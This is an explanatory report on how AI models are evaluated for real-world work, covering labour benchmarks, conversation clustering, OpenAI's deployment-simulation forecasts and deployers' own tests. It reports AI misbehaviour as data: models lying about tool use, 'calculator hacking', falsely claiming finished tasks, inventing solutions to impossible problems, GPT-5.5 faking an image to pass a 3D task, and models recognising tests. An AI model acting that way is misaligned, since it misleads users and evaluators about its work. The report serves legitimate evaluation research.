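GDPval includes the same number of tasks for each occupation, regardless of how many people work in it or use AI for it. Its average score therefore doesn't estimate the share of paid work a model can do or the model's success rate on the requests it will get. A developer could bring the average closer to that success rate by weighting occupations by their share of use, but this wouldn't fill the gaps in the catalogue.

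### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects from the freelance market, most of which a client had already paid for. The researchers advertised for freelancers in each suitable job category from Upwork, a site where clients hire freelancers, and bought samples of their past work. They then added some projects from elsewhere. After cleaning, they had 240 projects, each with a client's brief, input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted an advertisement for a tree-care company animated to fit a recorded voice.

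Three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept each AI attempt and whether it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's version. The majority verdict counts, and the share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems because almost every attempt failed when the benchmark launched. Two judges who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

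When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% (about 99 projects) for Fable 5.2 in November, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

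Part of the rise came from giving the agents a better setup. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise its work. The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. The same model would probably succeed less often for a user who gave it fewer tools or less time.

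A developer cannot assume that its model will manage an unfamiliar job just because a person could do it quickly. In GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. But the Center for AI Safety found no such fall on the index's freelance projects, where success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. Models could finish some long coding jobs in minutes but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

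The scoring rule can also affect how capable a model appears. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models scored 65% on average against a list of criteria. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tried met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model that does two thirds of a job correctly may be of little use to someone who has to redo the rest.

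### Work that the catalogues leave out

Both catalogues exclude physical work and most work that involves dealing with other people. GDPval also leaves out tasks that need personal data, a company's own software or extensive unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index has no tutoring, project management or customer service, and no jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. It also leaves out most legal categories because they involve personal information.

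Most of these exclusions make the tests easier to run and grade, but they also remove many situations that a deployed model will face. Mazeika and colleagues, however, dropped content writing and related categories because models could already do many of those projects, so including them would have added little information. This makes the index a better measure of progress, but its automation rate probably understates the share of all freelance projects that a model could complete.

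The briefs are also more complete than ordinary requests. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by cutting GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Users who don't know exactly what they want may write even vaguer requests.

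A catalogue of paid work also cannot represent people's personal uses, which make up most of the traffic on ChatGPT's consumer service. A developer needs records of use to cover those.

### Sorting conversations without reading them

A company's staff can't read millions of private conversations, and there are good reasons to limit how many they do read. Anthropic's system Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model to read them instead. The model first summarises each conversation, for example by what the user wanted, and leaves out identifying details. A second program turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and uses these to group the summaries. The language model then titles and describes each group and arranges the groups under broader headings. Clio discards groups that come from too few people,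 and another automated check looks for remaining private details. Analysts see the groups and their sizes instead of the conversations.

Clio doesn't need predefined categories, so it can reveal uses that the developer had not considered. The groups it found include people who asked Claude to interpret dreams and people who wanted crossword hints.

The study of ChatGPT by Chatterji and colleagues also used language models to protect users' privacy, but it sorted messages into categories the researchers had chosen beforehand. A fixed list makes it easier to compare one month with the next but tends to hide new uses. A developer can use open-ended grouping to find new uses and a fixed list to track their growth.

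Once a developer has found a group of similar conversations, it still has to build a test from them. Suppose Clio found a group of conversations in which people describe the wiring in their homes and ask whether it is safe. The developer could draw conversations at random from that group and ask electricians what a good answer to each would contain. It could then write instructions for an AI grader and check the grader's verdicts against the electricians'. Once the instructions are final, the developer can run the same test on every new model. But the test covers only the wiring group. Good-Turing estimation can suggest how much use falls outside the groups found so far, but it can't identify what that use is.

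### Replaying conversations through a new model

In deployment simulation, a developer replays recent conversations through an unreleased model to estimate how it will behave after release. The developer does not first have to turn each group of its records into a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI uses this method.

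The researchers first pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic. For each message, they delete everything that follows it in the conversation, including the old model's answer, and have the new model answer instead. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. They write grading instructions for every item on the list, freeze them, measure how often each misbehaviour occurs in the new answers, and use that rate as the forecast. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

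For example, if a grader finds 20 false claims about tools in 100,000 replayed answers, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. If the rate in real traffic is later found to be 30 per 100,000, the forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI removed account details and other identifying information beforehand, and used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. The list had 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as help with violent crime, and forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a search.

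### How accurate the forecasts were

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts tested real foresight, because Williams and colleagues made the others after the models had been released. They filed the first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

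These are some of the final forecasts, with all figures per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
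| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misrepresent its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted a small fall in emotional reliance, the problem OpenAI had failed to test for in GPT-5, but the rate more than doubled. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5 series. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21.

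Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did in seven (54%). When smaller changes were included, deployment simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

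The comparison covers only thirteen cases from three launches. For GPT-5.4 alone, the result was four out of four against two out of four. The difficult prompts failed in six cases. Three of those concerned extremist content, where every model had scored zero, so the test could not show a change in either direction.

On the measure that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The forecasts were closer to the actual rate than this assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. Before release, the developer doesn't know which group a misbehaviour will fall into, so the forecasts are more useful as a warning of large changes than as precise rates.

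To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. This ruled out errors from outdated requests, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors remained, probably because the replay used different software from the live product and could not fully reproduce its tools. Without those simulation faults, the largest error from outdated requests would have been a factor of about 2.5.

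### An unexpected misbehaviour

GPT-5.1 was the first model to show calculator hacking, in which it used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Nobody had put this on the list of misbehaviours, and it came from the new model rather than from users' old conversations. Williams and colleagues later found the problem by running their audit on a simulated launch of GPT-5.1. A developer that had run the audit at the time could have caught it before release.

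This is the best evidence that replaying conversations can reveal failures nobody has thought to test for, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. An audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of answers, assuming the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times in some 700,000 conversations. Success in detecting calculator hacking gives that assumption some support, but the audit might miss a subtler failure even if it appeared far more often.

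Rare failures are even harder to measure. OpenAI says that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs at exactly that rate has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200,000 messages. At the same rate across ChatGPT, it would affect 12,500 of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day. For such failures, OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests and red-teaming.

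### Whether models recognise the replay

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete conversations and say whether each was a real exchange or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For the study's conventional tests, which ranged from mathematics exams to attempts to provoke scheming, it did so between 98.9% and 100% of the time. The obvious clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

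A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it believed someone was testing its alignment. They found these signs in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, compared with 26.8% of the scheming tests. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and other surprises prompt such remarks, and that this explains why the rate was lower in the replay than in real use.

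These results make it unlikely that GPT-5.2 behaved well in the replay merely because it had noticed it was being tested. They can't rule out that the model suspected a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

### Replaying the work of agents

Agent sessions are harder to replay because the agent's next step depends on files, websites and programs that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services.

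They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. They gave another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra material, it picked the simulation 11.6% of the time. With all of it, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's sessions through GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. These tests check the simulator, but they don't show that the method can forecast how a new model will behave as an agent.

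### WildChat as a substitute for private records

Researchers outside the large companies have no such logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without their names. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent records. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons.

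In a follow-up with five OpenAI models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations, at a rate similar to that in real use. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new model's unusual behaviour. But prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agent work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

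Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning, which helps a grader judge whether the model knew that a statement was false. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading without this reasoning, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For one category, concealed uncertainty, they report the error "increasing by roughly 3x", which could mean that it roughly tripled or quadrupled.

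Because WildChat is public, anyone can put the same requests to different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to judge the answers. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal something about dangerous behaviour or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults. They also warn that GPT-5.4, as an OpenAI model, may favour OpenAI's models.

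### Requests that only a new model makes possible

A replay can show how a new model answers old requests, but it misses uses that people take up only because the new model can handle them. When OpenAI released a new image generator, for instance, the share of ChatGPT messages involving images rose. A replay of the previous month's conversations would have contained too few of these messages. A replay also stops after one answer, so it can't show what users would have asked next if the new model had succeeded where the old one failed.

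Even a small new use can make a forecast of rare failures wrong. Suppose the failure rate in a replay is 10 per 100,000 requests. After release, 1% of requests are of a new kind, and the model fails on 1% of those. This adds 10 failures per 100,000 requests, which roughly doubles the overall rate even though the forecast was right for the old uses.

The factor of 2.5 that Williams and colleagues attribute to outdated requests may understate this problem, because their models came out within about seven months of each other and offered broadly similar features. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence about a sudden change in what models can do. WildChat is a harder test because its users were writing to much weaker models two to three years earlier. The forecasts were fairly accurate for ordinary conversation but poor for agent work, which those models could hardly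 do. Some of that gap may reflect differences between WildChat's volunteers and ChatGPT's users rather than the passage of time.

Testing on the latest conversations helps developers keep up with gradual change. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though changes to the product's instructions may explain part of this. But recorded conversations, however recent, can't include uses that people haven't tried yet.

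Catalogues of paid work can partly fill the gap because they include jobs that models cannot yet do. In October 2025, when the best agent completed six of the index's 240 projects, few people had reason to ask a chatbot for finished architectural drawings. A developer watching only its conversation logs might have seen little demand for such drawings, but the index already included them. Testing on the index's projects could help the developer prepare for a use before its model became good enough to attract users. These catalogues omit work that nobody has paid a person to do, such as checking every contract in a large company again each night, which would have cost too much without AI.

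### Business traffic and downloaded models

OpenAI's replay left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and all traffic from other companies' products, so the forecasts provide little evidence about uses such as an insurer's claims assistant. The coding experiment shows that a company can replay its own employees' sessions, but OpenAI's staff are not typical business users. To cover the excluded conversations, a developer would need customers either to share their records or to run the replay themselves and report only the totals.

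The developer of a downloadable model may have no records of how people use it. It could replay WildChat, or conversations from a hosted version of the model if it offers one. Neither would show what people do with private copies, which they may have fine-tuned for purposes that the hosted service forbids. Sheahan and Carroll could check forecasts based on WildChat only because OpenAI had real ChatGPT traffic to compare them with. Nobody can make that comparison for a model that runs mostly on other people's machines.

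### Judging the quality of the work

All 20 rates in OpenAI's study concern misbehaviour. A low rate doesn't mean that the answers are good, since a model can be honest and harmless and still write a poor contract. OpenAI says that developers could use the method for any property of a model's behaviour, and in principle they could count useful answers too, but usefulness is harder to grade. A grader can catch a model that falsely claims to have run a search by comparing the claim with the record of tools used. Judging a business plan requires knowledge of the business, and a conversation log contains no professional's version for comparison.

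People can make only a limited number of these judgements. The index's judges took an average of 11.4 minutes per project. At that speed, one person would need more than nine years of full-time work to judge 100,000 answers. An AI grader would be far quicker, but it can badly misjudge absolute quality. The Center for AI Safety adjusted one to match human verdicts on older models, then tested it on two newer models. The grader passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

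In one of those projects, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. The picture looked good, and a grader would have had to open the 3D file to see that the 3D model was crude. The AI grader still ranked the AI models in nearly the same order as the people did. A developer can therefore use such a grader to compare a new model with its predecessor on thousands of replayed requests, but the developer still needs people who know the work to judge whether either is good enough.

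## How deployers test a model for their own task

OpenAI's replay left out business accounts, but businesses know what they use the model for. A use the developer never thought of is usually someone's ordinary work. For example, the developer may never hear that an insurer uses a model to sort its post, but the insurer knows from years of experience what arrives and where it should go.

The insurer has real letters, including the crumpled and confusing ones. It knows which team should have received each letter, and it knows roughly how serious a mistake is because its staff already deal with mistakes. It can therefore run a task-specific evaluation, which tests the model on the insurer's own task, using its own data and standard of success. This test has much of what made the lender's test of its credit-scoring system work, because the insurer knows what the model should do and what it will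 have to read.

### Defining the task and collecting cases

Deployers often struggle to say exactly what their task is. To build *AlphaEval*, a benchmark of workplace tasks, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) spent about a month with each of seven companies and turned the companies' work into 94 tests for AI agents. A firm that handles clinical-trial data first said it needed to convert Word documents into a structured file format. Meetings showed that the job also involved identifying the phases of a trial, finding the rules that trigger each step, matching them to fields on a form and checking the result against constraints. A model could therefore have passed a test of file conversion and still been useless to the firm.

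Suppose the insurer wants each letter to go to claims, complaints, policy changes or general enquiries. It should write down the possible mistakes along with the task. If a change of address goes to general enquiries, a clerk loses a few minutes. A complaint sent there may go unanswered until after the deadline for a reply.

The insurer then draws 400 letters at random from a full year's post, so that the sample includes letters from the renewal season and the winter storms. It uses other letters to write and improve the model's instructions. If it used the same letters for both, it could keep adjusting the instructions until the model got those 400 right, and the score would then be a poor guide to how the model will handle next month's post.

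Deployers can usefully add some cases that can't be completed as asked. When Lu and colleagues gave agents a purchasing problem with no possible solution, the agents made up a "best effort" solution in most of their answers instead of reporting that none existed. The insurer could add 20 letters meant for a different company and check whether the model flags them as belonging nowhere. It should score these letters separately because they were not part of the random sample.

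### Labelling the cases

The insurer's archive shows which team eventually dealt with each letter, and that team is a good first label. Two experienced clerks can then label the letters independently, without seeing the model's choice, and a supervisor can settle the disagreements. If the clerks often disagree, the categories need clearer definitions before anyone tests a model.

Past decisions make poor labels when they were partly a matter of taste. In one AlphaEval task, an agent had to pick six of 24 applicants for an internship, and the answer key was the employer's real interview list. No combination of model and product averaged more than 39 out of 100 on the recruitment tasks. If the employer also chose six, picking names at random would score about 25 on that task, and a second recruiter might not have scored highly either. The low scores may therefore reflect how unpredictable the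 employers' choices were as much as how capable the models were. Such a test also rewards a model for copying the employer's past mistakes.

### Choosing graders and checking them against people

A simple program can grade letter sorting by comparing the model's choice with the label. If the insurer also wanted the model to draft replies, someone would have to judge the drafts, and people can read only a limited number. Many deployers use another AI model as the grader. Before relying on it, they should have people grade a sample of the same answers and check how often its grades match theirs.

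Lu and colleagues compared an AI grader with two human experts on 1,000 judgements about whether an answer met a particular criterion. The experts agreed with each other 84.7% of the time. The grader agreed with the stricter expert 85.0% of the time and with the more lenient one 89.7%, so it was about as close to the experts as they were to each other, but leaned towards leniency. Agreement can also fall, as it did when the Center for AI Safety's grader was used on newer models, so deployers should repeat the check when they change the model under test.

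Grading more answers does not remove a grader's bias. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the effect with 350,000 judgements by nine AI graders. Let V be the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the systems under test, and B the variance that comes from a grader's liking for particular systems. With one grader and an unlimited number of test items, the reliability of the scores is at most

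V / (V + B)

where 1 is perfect. If B is half as large as V, one grader can never get above 0.67. With two graders, B is divided by two and the limit rises to 0.80. For MT-Bench, a widely used set of chat prompts, the limit for a single current grader was 0.798, just short of the 0.8 that researchers conventionally want. It was between 0.83 and 0.93 for the three other sets of prompts.

How the graders were asked made more difference than how many there were. When Anand gave them MT-Bench's instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers instead of a generic scoring guide, the number needed to reach 0.8 fell from 18 to three. Asking which of two answers was better, instead of asking for a score, raised the limit for one grader to 0.986. But a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Deployers who use this method should show the grader every pair in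 both orders.

To check whether a draft is good enough to send, the insurer could have the grader compare it with the reply its staff sent, provided that reply was acceptable. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for anyone who sets up an AI grader. The most useful for a deployer include what the criteria miss, whether the trial set included hard cases, and what harm a wrong verdict could cause.

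### Setting a pass mark and weighing the errors

A deployer that chooses a measure such as accuracy must also decide how high a score is enough. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, treat that threshold as a separate decision that reflects the values of whoever sets it. The insurer should set it before the test, because a manager who has already seen a score of 88% will be tempted to choose a threshold the model has passed, such as 85%.

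Suppose the insurer requires 90% accuracy. The model sorts 372 of the 400 letters correctly, which is 93%, with a 95% interval of about 2.5 percentage points either side. Even the lower end of the interval is above 90%, so the model passes.

The insurer then looks at the 40 handwritten letters separately. The model got only 30 of them right, or 75%, with an interval of about 13 points either side. Handwritten letters make up a tenth of the post but account for 10 of the 28 mistakes.

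They are also the expensive mistakes. Suppose an ordinary misdirected letter costs £4 in staff time, while an urgent one, such as a complaint with a deadline, costs £150 on average. The 28 mistakes then look like this:

| Letters | Number | Ordinary mistakes | Urgent mistakes | Total cost | Cost per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 360 | 17 | 1 | £218 | £0.61 |
| Handwritten | 40 | 3 | 7 | £1,062 | £26.55 |
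| All | 400 | 20 | 8 | £1,280 | £3.20 |

If a clerk can sort a letter for £1, including the cost of the clerk's own mistakes, the model is more than three times as expensive, even though it passed at 93%. The insurer would do better to give the typed letters to the model and the handwritten ones to the clerk. On these 400 letters, that would cost £258 (£218 for the model's mistakes and £40 for the clerk) instead of £400 for the clerk alone. The running cost of the model would be extra, and the insurer would need a reliable way to separate the two kinds of letter.

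The evidence for keeping the model off handwritten letters is stronger than the evidence for letting it sort typed ones. The estimate for handwritten letters is imprecise, but even if the true accuracy were 88%, near the top of the interval, the same mix of mistakes would cost more than £12 per letter. The case for letting the model sort typed letters depends on its having made just one urgent mistake in 360. If two of the ordinary mistakes had been urgent instead, the model would have cost £1.42 per letter, more than the clerk. Before going ahead, the insurer should test the model on a few hundred more urgent typed letters from its archive.

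Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) show in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* that a simple count of errors can hide how large some of them are. They gave OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the instructions from a 2016 contest in which statisticians had to write a single program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets they could not see. They had the model write 20 programs independently. Three did not run, eight were about as accurate as the middle-ranking human entries, and two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. On that scale, an effect of 0.8 counts as large.

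Any automatic check on the size of the result would catch errors that absurd. Another of the programs had a typical error of about three standard deviations, which is much easier to overlook but would also ruin a study. The study covers one task and a model that OpenAI has since replaced, so the proportions may not hold today. Its design is still worth copying, because all 20 programs came from the same request, and a deployer that had tried the request once could have seen a respectable result or a disastrous one. The insurer should likewise run at least some of its letters through the model several times.

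### Testing the whole product

Customers and staff use a model through a product, which also includes the model's instructions, tools, access to documents and user interface. Lu and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in four commercial agent products. It averaged 64.4 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.5 in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.2 scored 39.5 in Claude Code and 54.9 in GitHub Copilot. Claude Opus 4.6 also graded many of the tasks, so it may have favoured its own answers, but that can't easily explain the gap between products that ran the same model. The gap also appeared in the software tasks (71.0 against 54.7), where an automated browser graded the finished apps by trying them out.

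The insurer should test the whole system, including the scanner, by scanning the paper letters and checking which team each one reaches. A test that uses clean text typed from the letters will miss any mistake caused by a bad scan.

### Monitoring and retesting

After launch, the insurer will learn of some mistakes quickly, because the claims team will send back a letter that isn't a claim. Other mistakes take much longer to notice. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, whose makers learn about its mistakes from financial losses and delays for patients. The insurer can find mistakes sooner by having a clerk check a random sample of the model's decisions each week. All the teams interviewed for the study that used AI graders also had people check some answers. They sent answers the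 grader scored with low confidence to experts, and some also had people check a random sample of those it scored with high confidence.

Deployers should test each new version of a model, even if the developer says it is better. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because newer ones broke their products. The insurer can put the same 400 letters through both versions and compare the results letter by letter. Suppose the old version gets 372 right and the new one gets 376, because it corrects 14 of the old mistakes and makes 10 new ones. That split could easily be chance, like 14 heads in 24 coin tosses, so the insurer has no good evidence of an improvement and should read the 10 new mistakes before switching.

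A deployer's standard may also change. Several companies in AlphaEval raised their requirements during the project as the agents improved. A deployer that does this should rescore the old version of the model under the new standard, or it may wrongly conclude from a lower score that the new version is worse.

### What teams do in practice

Few teams follow the whole procedure. Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents between July and October 2025 and analysed the 86 systems in use or in a pilot phase. Of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check the agent's work and 52% used AI graders, with many using both. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams in depth. Fifteen had no fixed set of test cases and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Four of the other five built their tests largely from existing material, such as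 logs and support tickets.

In a smaller survey of 27 AI product companies, Lu and colleagues found that 17 had little confidence that model updates improved their products. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluation, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task. Both samples are small, and the researchers in the first survey recruited largely through their professional networks and events for people interested in agents. Teams that never think about evaluation were probably less likely to answer, so practice at other companies may well be worse.

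Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on other companies' models, mostly without specialist evaluation staff. Many relied on "vibe checks", as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update. The researchers defend these checks as a sensible response to unpredictable models, and OpenAI's experience partly supports their view.

The interviews also showed that teams collected results but couldn't work out what to fix, because a bad answer might come from the instructions, the document search or the model itself. Better scores would not solve this problem, but a team can look for the cause by changing one part at a time. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer about holiday pay, the team can paste the correct policy into the prompt and ask again. If the answer is now correct, the search was probably at fault. If it is still wrong, the cause is more likely to be the model or its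 instructions.

### When local tests disagree with public scores

The model with the best public score may not be the best one for a deployer's task. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranked models on question answering using only a public German dataset, then ranked them again after adding two internal datasets. Models moved by an average of 4.2 places, and about 41% moved by five or more. The two rankings were still similar overall, with a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means identical. But the leading models, which a deployer would be choosing between, moved more than the weak ones. Because the second ranking also includes the public data, a ranking based on the internal data alone would probably differ even more from the public one.

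Public scores are still useful. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) compared models on finding medical details in clinical text. Among the eight models with published MMLU scores, about 82% of pairs ranked in the same order on MMLU as on the task itself. A check designed for the task predicted the results better and needed no labels. Deployers can reasonably use public scores to draw up a shortlist, then choose from it by testing the models on their own cases.

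Rankings may carry over less well for agents. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) compares how different teams' agents ranked on public and hidden versions of the same tests. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 for planning, across 20 teams, but −0.13 for carrying out the plans, across 13 teams, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. Thirteen teams are too few to show that public results never carry over, but this finding gives deployers of agents little reason to rely on those results.

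### How people misjudge where a model will succeed

Many people decide what to use a model for after trying it on a few questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make that decision from so few questions. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements about questions from 79 tasks.

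For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, they often judged difficulty as they would for a human. For example, people who saw a model correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic. But Meta's Llama-2 got the economic calculation right and the arithmetic wrong.

A more capable model can therefore give more wrong answers in use, as Vafa and colleagues illustrate with two models. One can do only arithmetic, and the other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is better by any fixed test. But a user who sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and it will get everything right. A user who concludes that the second model can do all mathematics, and gives it equal amounts of all three kinds, will get wrong answers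 a third of the time. The use distribution in the formula for expected performance depends partly on what people believe about the model, so a developer can't treat it as fixed.

The researchers trained a small language model to predict the participants' judgements, then compared its predictions with the answers of eight models to see how well those models matched people's expectations. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much as right ones, as they might for medical advice, GPT-4 came last. But its score of 0.379 was only slightly below the 0.392 of the top-ranked model, Alpaca, a much less capable model. The researchers estimated the gap from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance may explain some of it. The safer conclusion is that GPT-4's greater ability did not make its failures easier for people to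 foresee.

Later research supports the general point. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites experiments in which people projected human notions of difficulty onto a model. In the controlled simulations of *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 10 points more trust in the AI after one task raised people's initial trust in it on the next task by three or four points, even when the tasks were unrelated. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues from earlier experiments that people often underestimate AI most where working with it would help most. Someone who relies on intuition may therefore reject a good use as well as adopt a bad one.

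Even a proper test of a closely related task may be a poor guide. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict facts about people and things from tables of data, using 316 tasks from 31 datasets. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in performance was between datasets, and the rest was between tasks that used the same dataset. This was partly because some facts are hard for anyone to predict. After the researchers allowed for how well a conventional program could do with training, the share between datasets rose to 53%. An insurer that has checked how well a model predicts which customers will renew still knows little about whether the model can predict which claims are fraudulent.

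### Testing with few labels or staff

Some deployers have plenty of cases but nobody to label them. Ren and colleagues looked for signs of success that need no labels. The spread of a model's predictions was a more reliable sign than the model's own estimate of how well it would do, because a common failure is to give almost the same answer every time. If a model puts the risk of fraud at about 30% for every claim, it is probably not distinguishing between the claims. A wide spread doesn't prove that the predictions are right. The researchers recommend using such signs to choose which uses to develop further, then running labelled tests where the stakes are high. They tested only models from the time of GPT-4o or earlier.

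In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) present a program that predicts a new model's accuracy on a deployer's unlabelled data. The program learns from a pool of other models how accuracy changed as the data became less like what those models had trained on. It then measures how far the deployer's data differ from the new model's training data and predicts accuracy from that difference. They built it for models that classify images or turn questions into database queries. An insurer that rents a commercial model would struggle to use it, because it doesn't have the model's training data.

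A deployer that has no test can have AI build one. *TaskEval* (Widanapathiranage, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that starts from a description of the task and a sample input. It suggests errors the model is likely to make, lets the user correct that list, and then produces a checking program and a screen for human reviewers. For a model that reads numbers off charts, it redraws the chart from those numbers and shows it beside the original so that a reviewer can quickly spot differences. Each correction the reviewer makes also becomes a label for later tests.

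In a small trial, 28 of 30 redrawn charts (93%) matched the extracted numbers. For questions about documents, the tool highlighted the passages that supported an answer, and 27 of 30 cases (90%) met the researchers' standard. The tool's displays were usually sound, but these figures don't measure how many of the model's errors a reviewer would catch with them. Widanapathiranage and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator itself has to be evaluated.

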